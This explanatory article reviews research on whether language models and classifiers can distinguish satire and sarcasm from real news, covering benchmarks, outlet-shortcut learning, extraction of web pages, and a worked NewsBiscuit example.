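# Can language models tell satire from reporting in news about AI?

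## What separates satire from reporting, and what does an AI system see of the difference?

Satirical news is invented or exaggerated material in the form of a news report. Its writers want to amuse readers or criticise someone, and they expect readers to recognise that the story is untrue. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of its subjects. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can come across satire when they search the web for news and write answers from the pages they find. A model may present a satirical story as fact, which is a false acceptance, or treat a true report as satire, a hoax or an invention, which is a false dismissal.

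### Truth and intention

Most material that looks like news can be sorted by whether its content is true and whether the writer means the reader to believe it. *Defining "Fake News"* (Tandoc, Lim and Ling, 2017) reviewed 34 academic articles that used the term "fake news" and placed each kind of content on nearly the same two scales, its reliance on facts and its author's immediate intention to deceive.

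| Kind of text | Is the content true? | Does the writer mean the reader to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Yes | Yes |
| Honest error | No | Yes, and the writer believes it too |
| False news | No | Yes, though the writer knows better |
| Hoax | No | Yes, at least for a time |
| Satire | In part or not at all | No |
| Parody (comic imitation of a known form) | Usually not | No |
| Irony | Not in its literal sense | No; the reader should grasp another meaning, often the opposite |
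| Sarcasm (irony aimed at a target) | Not in its literal sense | No; the reader should notice the jab |

Only the writer's knowledge separates honest error from false news. Tandoc and colleagues cite the usual terms for this, misinformation for sharing false information inadvertently and disinformation for sharing it deliberately. A chatbot that repeats a joke as fact fits neither term comfortably, though honest error is the nearest match. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI errors in Harvard's misinformation journal, points out that most remedies for misinformation assume someone who intends to communicate something, and that a model's errors need not have such a person behind them.

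The distinction between satire and parody is less clear than the table suggests. According to Tandoc and colleagues, satire comments on real events in a comic format, as the American television programme *The Daily Show* does, while parody makes up its stories, as the website The Onion does. Researchers who test language models mostly ignore this distinction. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, used a collection of Reddit posts with a single "Satire/Parody" category, and nearly everyone's data includes The Onion as a satirical source. It is therefore more practical to use "satire" in the wider sense that includes parody. A satirical article in this sense may contain true statements, so a system cannot treat every sentence in it as false.

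Readers can also miss the writer's intention. In 2012 the website of China's *People's Daily* ran a 55-page photo spread on Kim Jong Un, prompted by an Onion item that had named him the sexiest man alive. The item was still satire, even though its new readers had missed the joke.

### Why the form of a text cannot settle the matter

A satirical article normally has a headline, a neutral tone, a quoted spokesman and perhaps a dateline (the line that gives place and date), and the joke depends on these features. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) describes how this works using a term from literary criticism, the unreliable narrator. A journalist figure reports absurd events in a serious tone, and the satire comes from the gap between that account and what the real author thinks, so little of the humour remains without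 the serious tone.

Writers of fabricated news also copy the form of news reports to seem credible. Chhetri and colleagues note that programs trained to separate satire from real news often pick out fake news as well, because satire and fake news share patterns of wording. A report-like form therefore shows only that a text resembles news. To judge what the text is, a reader must rely on its content, which may be too absurd to believe, and on provenance signals, meaning information about where a text comes from and what kind of text it is, such as an outlet's name or a satire label. Some of these signals are faint. Tandoc and colleagues found that, apart from boasts such as a readership of 4.3 trillion, little on The Onion's own pages distinguished it from a mainstream news source.

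### How a news text reaches a model

An article can reach a model through training, text a user pastes into the chat, or a search. Each of these may leave out different parts of the page.

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. Anthropic's listed sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5 include publicly available internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Web pages arrive as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. Developers run a program called an extractor to keep the text and remove navigation bars, hidden elements and styling. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three extractors. One, jusText, cuts a page into blocks and judges each by its length, share of links and share of common words. Another, trafilatura, also tries to keep lists and comments. The choice of extractor strongly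 affects which pages remain. After identical filtering, only 39% of the surviving pages were kept with more than one of the three extractors.

Standard training text also lacks the page's web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes placing each document's address before its text, and reports that a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way needed 33% less data to match a standard one. The experiment did not concern satire, but when an article's text contains no label, the address may be the best clue to its source.

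A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, including any data used for finetuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of documents. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.8 and says that a model may be unaware of later events. The training data therefore includes little or no satire published after the cutoff, and it may also lack the real events that a reader would compare the satire with.

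When a user pastes in text from an article, the model reads it in context, that is, while answering. It gets only what the user selected, which is often the headline and the paragraphs without the top of the page.

A search-augmented system is a language model that is given retrieved web pages and writes its answer from them. It works roughly as follows.

1. The model turns the user's question into search queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about home internet service to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded their searches. ChatGPT's model wrote about four keyword-style queries per question, kept 43% of the question's words, and composed new queries on every run.
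2. A search engine ranks pages against those queries. In the same recordings, closeness in meaning counted for more than shared words, although neither explained much of the order.
3. The system extracts text from the chosen pages and places it in the model's context. This may be a snippet of a few lines or the body of the page.
4. The model writes an answer and cites some of its sources. ChatGPT's model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three.

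Chen and Koudas used small models and commercial questions, so the numbers may well differ for news. The order of the steps should not.

Search ranking offers only limited protection against satire. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the Chinese search company Baidu, describe in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* how ordinary web search scores a page on relevance to the query, authority, freshness and quality. Authority depends on the type of site (government, company and so on), and quality on how clearly the page presents its content. A well-made satirical article published this morning can score well on freshness and quality. Zhong and colleagues argue that these limits of ranking mattered less when a person opened the page and judged it. In AI search, the model reads the page and the user mostly sees the finished answer, so a bad source is harder to spot.

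Search products differ in what they give the model at the extraction step. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, lists four fields for each result: the address, the title, the date of the last update and the content. None of these fields is for genre. Newer versions also let Claude write code that filters the results for relevance to the request before they enter its context. AWS's *Web Search* describes a search that returns titles, addresses and snippets, with a separate operation to fetch the page. In OpenAI's *Web search*, the model can search, open a page or look for words within it, and developers can set how much of the search results it sees. Two systems may therefore cite the same page when one has read all of it and the other only a snippet.

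### A worked example

On 5 August 2026, the British site NewsBiscuit published *AI chatbot errors intentional, claims developer*, a short piece by a contributor who writes as eppursimuove (2026). In the story, a spokesman for Uberdork, which makes an app named Gerard, says that chatbots make mistakes on purpose. The company wants its product to feel like a friend who knows a fair amount but bluffs when he reaches the limit of his knowledge. The spokesman adds that market research shows many people find chatbots too accurate, so Uberdork plans another one, Billybob, that will give Trump supporters only Trump's view of the world.

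Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for the model, which was released on 1 September 2026. The model cannot have learned the story in training, so it would have access to it only if a search returned it or a user pasted it in.

A person who opens the page can see many signs that the story is satire. The slogan at the top is "The UK's original fake news", and the menu offers a caption competition and a writers' room. Below the story are tags reading "Comedy", "Satire" and "Fake News", and near them is a link to a piece about Muppets taking over FIFA. Other clues in the story itself are the company's name, a jibe that excludes Fox News from the trustworthy sites, and a motive that no spokesman would admit to.

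An extractor that keeps only the body of the article removes much of this.

| Cue | Where it stands | In the body text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Site slogan | Header | No |
| "Comedy", "Satire" and "Fake News" tags | Below the article | No |
| Other joke headlines | Below the article | No |
| Outlet's name | Header, address, metadata, notice after the story | Only if the extractor keeps the notice |
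| Invented company and app | Story | Yes |
| Absurd motive | Story | Yes |

The table assumes that the extractor keeps the story and drops everything else, which real extractors don't always do. jusText's rules count against blocks of a few short links, like the tag list, but a program that tries to preserve lists might keep it. The invitation after the story to join NewsBiscuit's WhatsApp channel is an ordinary paragraph, so an extractor could keep that too. It names the outlet but not the genre. A system that converts the entire page to text would keep the slogan and the tags, which would make it easy for its model to recognize the story as satire.

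The word "satire" appears in none of the page's meta tags, the descriptive fields in its code that browsers do not display. They give the site's name as NewsBiscuit and the type of page as "article", and the description repeats the opening of the story. The page title is just the headline, without the site's name, so of the four fields in Anthropic's search results, only the address would reliably identify the outlet. A model could use the address if it had learned in training what NewsBiscuit is. The site also files the story under "News in Brief" and "Science/Business", and either category would wrongly suggest reporting if it survived extraction.

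The remaining cues are in the content, and recognizing them takes some knowledge of the world. A reader will find Uberdork suspicious only if they suspect that no such company exists, but a model would be equally unfamiliar with a real firm founded after its cutoff. The motive is a better clue, but a one-sentence summary can reduce it to the statement that a developer calls chatbot errors a deliberate feature, which no longer sounds much like a joke. A user who asked whether chatbot errors are intentional would be using almost the same words as the headline, and there may be few serious pages that phrase it that way.

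### Labelling, explaining and not repeating

People who ask whether an AI system "understands" satire tend to conflate three abilities. The first is identifying the NewsBiscuit text as satire when asked what kind of text it is. The second is explaining the joke, which here means recognising that the piece mocks both overconfident chatbots and people who want news that flatters their prejudices. The third, which matters most to someone looking for news, is not repeating the claims as fact. For example, a system asked why chatbots make mistakes should not report that Uberdork builds the mistakes in.

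A model can explain an article's satire and still repeat its inventions as fact, as Gupta and colleagues found with 500 articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site, and 500 from The Onion. They presented the task as satire analysis, so the models did not have to identify the articles as satire. Each model had to name the real event, person or phenomenon behind the article and explain the satire. Another model scored both parts from 1 to 5. With the instructions built on the unreliable narrator, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, averaged 3.57 for explaining the Australian articles and 1.97 for naming their real-world targets. Across the small models, roughly half of the answers got the lowest score for the real-world target, often because the model had restated the article's invented people and events as literal fact.

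In one Betoota article, a girlfriend looks up from her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. A small model earned full marks for explaining the joke, but in the same answer it described the woman as a real influencer with a follower count and a job in recruitment. Another experiment marked each sentence of an article as real or exaggerated before the model saw it, but scores for the real-world target fell in 14 of 16 comparisons.

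Larger models did far better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.00 for explanation and 4.54 for the real-world target on 100 Betoota articles. The target scores are more reliable than the explanation scores, because the three human raters who checked a sample of 50 answers agreed well on the targets and poorly on the explanations. However, the task was to analyse an article already known to be satire, whereas a search-augmented system would usually get the article as one of two dozen search results while answering a question about something else.

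A correct answer also doesn't prove that the system recognized the satire. If the NewsBiscuit page ranks twentieth in the search results and the model cites three other pages, Uberdork won't appear in the answer, even if the model would have treated it as real.

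## How well do models recognise irony and sarcasm in short texts?

The simplest case is a single ironic remark. Suppose a colleague writes, "The new AI assistant has saved me so much time." The remark is probably sincere if the assistant has just turned two hours of meeting notes into a usable page, but it is ironic if the assistant has invited forty clients to the wrong meeting and the colleague has spent the afternoon apologising.

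A reader can recognise irony by comparing a statement's literal meaning with what the speaker probably believes, which the reader infers from their shared knowledge of the situation. A mismatch suggests irony, but it could also suggest a lie, which is why Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, count noticing the speaker's mocking attitude as part of understanding irony. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* uses the role of shared knowledge in its experiment, changing the background information in a scenario so that the last statement could come across as either sincere or sarcastic. A model that receives only the sentence must guess the background and the speaker's beliefs and attitude.

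### Sarcasm written by machines

Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models detected sarcasm almost perfectly in model-generated text but did no better than random guessing on natural human speech. They examined the models' internal states and the predictability of the texts, and intervened in the models to see what caused their answers. They attribute the gap to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the test data. They conclude that the models used statistical regularities found in generated text but not in human speech, and missed the cues that make a remark ironic.

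A classifier that learns a shortcut can fail completely on new data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) shows this on a related task, detecting fake news. Haroon finetuned a small multilingual model on Urdu news in which the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, then tested it on a second collection in which both kinds were about 160 or 170 words long. The model labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although half were real, apparently because it had learned that long articles are fake.

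The largest recent comparison of models on sarcasm, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), uses synthetic text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 posts about academic research, with instructions to make them easy for a person but hard for a classifier to categorise. In one post, the writer is "deeply impressed" by a classroom trial of mindfulness that raised marks by 0.8 points out of 100. Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all put it in the same category. Half of the collection is sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misclassified.

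In September 2025 Haman gave the posts to 59 inexpensive models. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all 500 of the hard sarcastic posts, while Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4%. The other 500 posts were split evenly among five categories. Among these, the average model recognised 52% of the sarcastic posts and at least 93% of the posts in every other category. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm in the mindfulness post, and the rest classified it as genuine praise.

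The finding by Mahato and colleagues casts some doubt on the high scores, though perhaps less than one might expect. Models wrote both the sincere and the sarcastic posts in Haman's test, so a trace common to all machine text could not separate the two. But the sarcastic posts typically paired exaggerated praise with weak evidence, and a model could do well by spotting that pattern. The test also has no human baseline. Haman checked all the labels alone, and a perfect score means agreement with three strong models on posts that those models found clear. The gap between the models that scored 4% and 100% is still informative, because both read the same posts. The test does not show whether the higher-scoring model would still reach 100% on posts by real people.

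### Comparisons with people

SemEval, a series of contests in which research teams test their software on the same language tasks, included irony in 2018 and sarcasm in 2022. The 2018 collection has 4,601 tweets, just under half of them ironic. Most teams in those years trained a model specifically for the task. When general chatbots arrived, researchers began comparing them directly with people.

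In 2023, Strachan and colleagues tested people and models on twelve very short stories, each ending in an ironic or sincere remark, and asked whether the speaker believed it. Fifty people took the test, and each model took it in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the people, while GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B scored lower. GPT-3.5 got every sincere remark right but took some ironic ones literally. The stories spelled out the situation, so they tested reasoning from known facts. Language models did worse on collections with less context. *SarcasmBench* (2024) found that even GPT-4, the best of the language models, trailed smaller models trained on examples of sarcasm.

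Cheap models from 2025 correctly interpret nearly all the posts that Haman selected because GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread them. Haman warns that conclusions drawn from that older model may no longer hold. Newer and stronger models have come out since those tests.

People often disagree about sarcasm, which makes their ratings a less reliable baseline for models. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, had 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, and eight model set-ups rate 25 sentences for sarcasm. Agreement was low among the people and among the models, although the people and most of the models had agreed well within their own groups on the sentiment and political leaning of other sentences. One sentence meant as an extreme case of sarcasm was "You've really outdone yourself this time", which someone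 could also say sincerely after an excellent dinner.

### Whose label counts

Every score in this field measures agreement with a label, and researchers have obtained labels in three main ways. The cheapest is to collect posts with a hashtag such as #sarcasm, which yields a lot of data but many false positives. The second is to pay outside readers to judge each text, though their interpretation may not match what its author meant. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) asks who would count as an expert on sarcasm. The third is to ask each text's author.

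Sarcasm labels from hashtags, outside readers and the writers themselves disagree badly. *iSarcasm* (2019) introduced a collection of tweets labelled by their writers. Detectors that had done well against hashtags or outside readers' labels failed on it, and outside readers had an F-score of only 0.616 against the writers' labels. The F-score, or F1, combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are sarcastic) with recall (the share of sarcastic texts that are flagged). It is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

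*Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) used texts from the 2022 SemEval contest, which were labelled by their writers. Five native speakers judged each of 1,400 English texts. They also judged 200 pairs, each with a sarcastic text and its writer's sincere rewording.

| Who judged | Is this text sarcastic? (F1) | Which of these two is sarcastic? (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
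| Majority vote of the five people | 0.613 | 97.0% |
| People taken individually | 0.523 | 81.9% |
| Best system in the contest | 0.605 | 87.0% |

The majority vote caught 161 of the 200 sarcastic texts in the first task, a recall of 0.81. It also marked 164 of the 1,200 sincere texts as sarcastic, so precision was about 0.50. On average, 86% of the votes on a text went to the majority label, which suggests that the errors came from shared misreadings of the author's intent rather than careless answers. When readers saw both versions of a text, they nearly always picked the right one, so the tone itself gave them little trouble. A text on its own often didn't give them enough information to judge.

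The best system did about as well as the majority vote and far better than a coin toss, which would score around 0.22 here. So a program can learn something about human sarcasm, and the collapse that Mahato and colleagues describe need not apply to every system. It is unclear how much higher a system could score. When authors label their own texts, 0.6 may be near the limit of what can be inferred from the text alone. A much higher score is possible against readers' labels, but a model could reach it by predicting how readers react, including where they misread the author.

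Some researchers have stopped looking for a single right answer. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which systems predicted how a group of raters would divide, or what a particular rater would choose. One of its datasets has about 7,000 English exchanges, rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6 by the speaker and several observers. In one exchange, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi", which four observers rated 1, 3, 1 and 2. Predicting that spread describes the disagreement better than a yes or no, but an assistant summarising the news still has to decide whether to pass a claim on.

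### Missing context, language and culture

Some of these errors occur because the text gives readers too little context. The human majority misjudged a sarcastic text whose writer was "really happy" that the weather had stayed the same all weekend, which nobody can classify without knowing what the weather was like. Abu Farha and colleagues found that many of the hardest examples needed such extra context. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025), which compared models' paraphrases of ironic posts with the meanings their writers had supplied, likewise attributes poor matches to missing context and a lack of explicit markers of irony.

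Recognising sarcasm about AI news will often require knowledge of recent events. A post that congratulates a company on "another careful launch" is sarcastic only to readers who know that the previous launch went badly. A model whose knowledge cutoff falls before that launch won't know this unless it finds out through a search. None of the tests described here measured the effect of this gap in knowledge, because none focused on AI news.

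The language of a text also affects how well models detect sarcasm. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) finetuned a small model to detect sarcasm in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It reached 84% accuracy and beat four much larger general models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), detection carries over poorly from varieties such as British or Australian English to others such as Indian English, especially for sarcasm. In Nigeria, a writer can signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that test collections drawn from English alone do not capture this.

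Readers from different backgrounds also interpret the same words differently. One team in the contest run by Leonardelli and colleagues gave its model information about each rater, such as age, gender and nationality. Nationality and ethnicity improved the model's predictions the most. A model's score on English texts is therefore little reason to trust it with jokes from elsewhere, even jokes in English.

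### From a remark to an article

Satirical articles may run to several hundred words, much longer than the texts in these tests. *SEVADE* (2025), a system for detecting irony, used four standard collections, and the one with the longest texts averages 68 words per text. The irony in satirical articles also works differently. The colleague's remark about the assistant means roughly the opposite of what it says, but when the spokesman in the NewsBiscuit story explains that chatbot errors are deliberate, the sentence does not mean that they are accidental. The mockery lies in the story as a whole, so a program that checked the article one sentence at a time might find no sarcasm.

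At a research school in 2023, participants gave ChatGPT 50 headlines from The Onion and 50 from HuffPost, a real news site, and asked which were sarcastic. According to the figures in *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), it recognised 28 of the Onion headlines and wrongly flagged seven from HuffPost. In one case it missed a joke that relied on the statement being obvious. A headline that states something everybody knows can be true, so the reader has no false literal meaning to reject. Specially trained models had reached almost 90% on the full collection of headlines, but they were trained on headlines from the same two outlets and may have learned to recognise house style as well as humour. The ChatGPT result is too old to indicate how often a current model would fail.

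News satire is delivered much like deadpan sarcasm, one of seven types of sarcasm that *Sarc7* (2025) asked models to tell apart. Gemini 2.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.37 averaged over the types. The task is demanding, and a model can notice sarcasm without naming its type correctly. Still, the result suggests that a model can be good at spotting sarcasm without having a good grasp of how a particular joke works.

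A very low score on short texts is probably a bad sign for articles as well. If a small model misses the sarcasm in absurd praise for a 0.8-point gain, it may well take an absurd quotation from a chatbot company at face value too. A high score is less informative, because the model may never have had to judge a story whose sentences are each plausible on their own. But an article usually offers more evidence than a tweet. The weather tweet contained nothing readers could check, whereas the text of the NewsBiscuit story contains several clues. The outlet's purpose is also public, which removes much of the dispute over labels. A model that does badly on tweets could therefore do quite well on whole articles if it receives enough of the page.

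## How well do models separate satirical articles from real ones?

Researchers can easily label satire by outlet, because an outlet's purpose is public. They download every article from a site such as The Onion and mark it as satire, then do the same with a newspaper and mark everything as real. Nobody has to read the articles or argue about what a writer meant, so the collections can be very large. But this method has a flaw that makes many of the field's near-perfect scores hard to trust.

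### How a classifier can learn the outlet and miss the satire

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, suspected that classifiers trained on such collections mostly learn to recognise publishers. It could happen like this:

1. The training data comes from a limited set of outlets, and all the articles from one outlet have the same label.
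2. Training adjusts the classifier until it makes few mistakes on those articles. Anything that separates the two groups helps, including things unrelated to humour, such as a site's name or the usual length of its articles.
3. These features are easier to learn than a joke. Once they have brought the number of mistakes close to zero, the classifier gains almost nothing from learning anything else.
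4. The researcher tests the classifier on other articles from the same outlets. The same features appear there, so the score is high.
5. Someone then uses it on an article from a new outlet. The familiar features are missing, and the classifier has little else to go on.

McHardy and colleagues collected almost 330,000 German articles from four news sites and eleven satirical ones. An outlet's own name was typically among the most common words in its articles. "Postillon" ranked third at Der Postillon, the site that supplied more than half of the satire. Satirical articles averaged 269 words and real ones 663, so length alone would have helped tell them apart.

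Testing on new satirical sites does not fully solve the problem. An earlier English collection uses different satirical sites for training and testing, but its real news comes from the same six sites in both. McHardy and colleagues point out that a classifier could learn to recognise those six and call everything else satire. Such a classifier might label a true report about AI as satire because it came from an unfamiliar newsletter.

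In *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, Stöckl (2018) measured how much the performance of a classifier for German news drops on new outlets. The classifier reached 99% accuracy in one test, but on outlets absent from its training data, its accuracy was 88.2% and its F1 was 0.763. Much of what it had learned still applied to the new outlets, perhaps because satirical sites have similar writing styles as well as similar humour.

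### Training against the shortcut

McHardy and colleagues tried to stop their classifier from using the outlet. They built it in three parts. A shared part turned each article into a list of numbers. A satire detector used these numbers to predict whether the article was satire, and an outlet detector used them to predict which of the 15 sites had published it. Training improved both detectors in the usual way, but it also pushed the shared part towards numbers that made the outlet hard to identify. Researchers call this adversarial training. In each step, the shared part changed according to this rule:

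θ ← θ − η (∂J_satire/∂θ − λ ∂J_outlet/∂θ)

θ stands for the adjustable values in the shared part and η for the size of the step. J_satire and J_outlet are the two detectors' errors, and the derivatives give the effect of a small change in θ on each error. Because of the minus sign before λ, a step that lowers the satire error also tends to raise the outlet error. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the outlet.

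Without adversarial training, the F1 was 0.665 for detecting satire and 0.493 for identifying outlets. With λ set to 0.2, the satire score was almost unchanged at 0.660, while the outlet score fell to 0.395, close to the 0.378 from always predicting the most common outlet. The outlet detector now predicted the Süddeutsche Zeitung for 98.2% of articles. So the classifier could apparently detect satire about as well with much less information about the publisher. With λ at 0.7, the satire score also fell, to 0.566, which suggests that some features help to identify both satire and particular outlets.

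McHardy and colleagues also examined which words the classifier gave the most weight. In one article from Der Postillon, the ordinary version focused on "dpo", the site's parody of the news agency abbreviation "dpa", while the adversarial version ignored "dpo" and focused on "series of murders". In another article, the adversarial version picked out the joke, a proposal to let refugees bring their families only if their mothers-in-law came too.

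These are two selected examples. The test articles came from the same 15 outlets as the training articles, so the experiment did not measure whether adversarial training helps with a new outlet. Both the ordinary version and the one with λ at 0.2 missed about half of the satire.

### Removing the style from the articles

Ozturk, Cekinel and Karagoz (2024), in *Make Satire Boring Again*, changed the training articles instead. They compared satire from the Turkish site Zaytung with real news from Anadolu Agency and found no overlap between the ten most characteristic words of each source. They then had ChatGPT rewrite 200 Zaytung articles in a plainer style, hoping to preserve the satire. In one original, NASA halts its Mars programme because its rover's photos got 2 million likes on Instagram instead of the expected minimum of 10 million. ChatGPT's version kept the disappointing response and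 the halted programme but left out followers' mocking comments.

The researchers finetuned several models on 200 satirical and 200 real articles. They used the satirical articles in their original form, half rewritten or all rewritten. They then tested the models on the remaining Turkish articles and on about 29,000 English headlines from The Onion and HuffPost. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models.

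| Satirical training articles | XLM-RoBERTa, Turkish articles | XLM-RoBERTa, English headlines | Llama-3.1-8B, Turkish articles | Llama-3.1-8B, English headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 52.5% | 67.3% | 71.0% |
| Half rewritten | 96.6% | 63.4% | 89.2% | 64.9% |
| All rewritten | 93.6% | 56.5% | 65.3% | 69.5% |

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, fell from nearly perfect to little better than chance. Its F1 on the English headlines, averaged over the two categories, was 0.35, about what a program gets by giving every headline the same label. The outlet's style can't explain the whole drop, because the second test also changed the language and used headlines instead of articles. But rewriting half of the satire raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, so the original style must have contributed.

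Llama did best on the English headlines when it had trained on the original articles. Ozturk and colleagues suspect that its initial training had already included material from The Onion and HuffPost. Llama's 71.0% score also excludes about a fifth of the headlines, for which it gave no usable label.

Rewriting can remove the satire along with the style. One of the researchers judged that a reader who knew little about Turkish politics could take 29 of the 200 rewritten articles for real news. Of these, 28 came from instructions that told ChatGPT to delete the satirical sentences, and one came from instructions that only asked for plainer language.

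### Full articles, headlines and single words

Researchers can also choose real articles that match the satirical ones. In *Using Large Language Models for Identifying Satirical News in Brazilian Portuguese*, Wick-Pedro, Silva and colleagues (2024) matched 150 articles from the satirical site Sensacionalista with real ones by hand. In one real report, Brazil's first lady jumped into a lake to save her dog. In the satirical version, the dog had jumped in because it was depressed about living with the president. Since both texts cover the same event, a classifier cannot separate them by subject.

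The best model, finetuned on the first 400 characters of each article, correctly classified 58 of 60 full test articles, but 47 when given only the headlines. The model had not trained on headlines alone, which may explain part of the drop, but a headline also contains much less evidence. A search-augmented system that receives a title and a short snippet may have a similar disadvantage.

Wick-Pedro and colleagues then compared the words that influenced the classifications with the parts of the headlines that people had marked as satirical. Words inside and outside the marked parts contributed about equally. In one real article, the influential words included "Wednesday" and the name of a district of Rio. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned Sensacionalista's style, although it may also have found signs of satire that people overlooked. The results fit either explanation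 because all the satire came from one site.

Headlines allow a closer match between satirical and serious text. *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019) introduced Unfun.me, an online game for collecting pairs of headlines, one satirical and one lightly edited to look serious. Changing a single word is often enough. Both headlines have nearly the same outlet style, so a classifier has to detect the joke. The serious version need not be true, though, so a model could do well on such pairs and still be unable to tell whether an event had happened.

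### Sentences labelled by people

*SeLeRoSa* (Smădu, Iuga and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgements of individual sentences instead of outlet labels. Its 13,873 sentences come from articles on satirical and ordinary Romanian news sites, with the names of people, places and organisations replaced by general tags. Six students labelled the sentences, with at least three judging each one, and 5,694 were labelled satirical by majority vote.

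Pairs of students agreed on a sentence's label 71.1% of the time, and individual labels matched the majority label 85.5% of the time. The second figure is inflated because each student's vote helped decide the majority. If exactly three people judged every sentence, one of them dissented on about 43% of the sentences. That is a lot of disagreement, perhaps because a sentence taken out of a satirical article can be entirely ordinary.

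Smădu and colleagues tested some models with only a prompt and finetuned others on 9,800 of the sentences. Labeling every test sentence as factual would have scored 59.5%.

| Model | Accuracy with a prompt | Accuracy after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| RoGemma 2 9B (adapted to Romanian) | 58.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | Not tested |
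| o4-mini | 72.5% | Not tested |

Most of the prompted models' errors were ordinary sentences wrongly labeled satirical. The prompted Gemma 3 models made this error on between 32% and 52% of all test sentences. Finetuning reduced this to under 20%. The prompt may have contributed by suggesting satire, since it asked whether each sentence was satirical. A news assistant that made this error would dismiss real reporting as satire.

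OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, came close to the finetuned models without special training. Reasoning had also helped an older model, Jais-chat. In *Comparison of Multilingual and Bilingual Models for Satirical News Detection*, Abdalla, Joshi and colleagues (2024) prompted it to work step by step, and it reached an F1 of 0.80 on English satirical news.

Finetuning also did consistently better than prompting in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two on ten collections in five languages. The most accurate prompts generally contained a codebook, a set of definitions and rules with examples of borderline cases. This is only indirect evidence, because none of the collections was about satire and the prompted models were fairly small. However, a codebook for satire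 would be easy to try.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. In October 2026, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues replaced parts of the Romanian sentences with English, German, French or Italian (*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*). Specialists checked a sample of the results and kept 391 sentences. On these, Gemma 4 31B, when prompted, had an average F1 of 0.681 over the two categories and GPT-5 mini had 0.695, while some older open models scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Finetuning raised Gemma 4 to 0.726. The 391 sentences are all variations on 50 originals, so the small differences between the best models may not mean much. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, so the strongest current models may well do better.

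### Satire against other false content

The tests so far compared satire with real news. For their WISE comparison, Chhetri and colleagues instead tested whether models could separate satire from content meant to mislead. They used the titles of 20,000 Reddit posts, of which half were satire or parody, a quarter were misleading content and a quarter were manipulated content. They finetuned ten small models and tested each on posts held out of its training data.

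The most accurate model, MiniLM, classified 87.58% of the titles correctly. The least accurate classified 82.4% correctly, with only about 4.4 million parameters, the values a model learns in training. A model that small can store little information about the world, so it probably relied on wording. It is unclear whether that wording reflects satire or the habits of particular groups of Reddit users, and Chhetri and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other platforms.

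Models with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. RoBERTa-base recognised 92% of the satire but also labelled about 17% of the deceptive posts as satire, while MiniLM's errors were more evenly divided. This difference matters to a platform deciding which posts to remove, because it could delete satire or leave up a deliberate falsehood. A news assistant should repeat neither as fact, so it needs to distinguish both from true reports, which WISE did not include.

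### Explaining The Onion and The Betoota Advocate

The October 2026 study of The Onion and The Betoota Advocate by Gupta and colleagues examined more than the labels models gave articles. As the first section described, the small models it tested often restated an article's invented claims as fact, even though each model could run up to four web searches per article and see three results from each.

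The table gives scores from 1 to 5 for naming the real-world target. The plain prompt asked for a straightforward explanation, while the narrator prompt explained what an unreliable narrator is and asked for the analysis in four steps.

| Model | Betoota, plain prompt | Betoota, narrator prompt | Onion, plain prompt | Onion, narrator prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.01 | 1.96 |
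| Mistral-7B | 1.76 | 1.97 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
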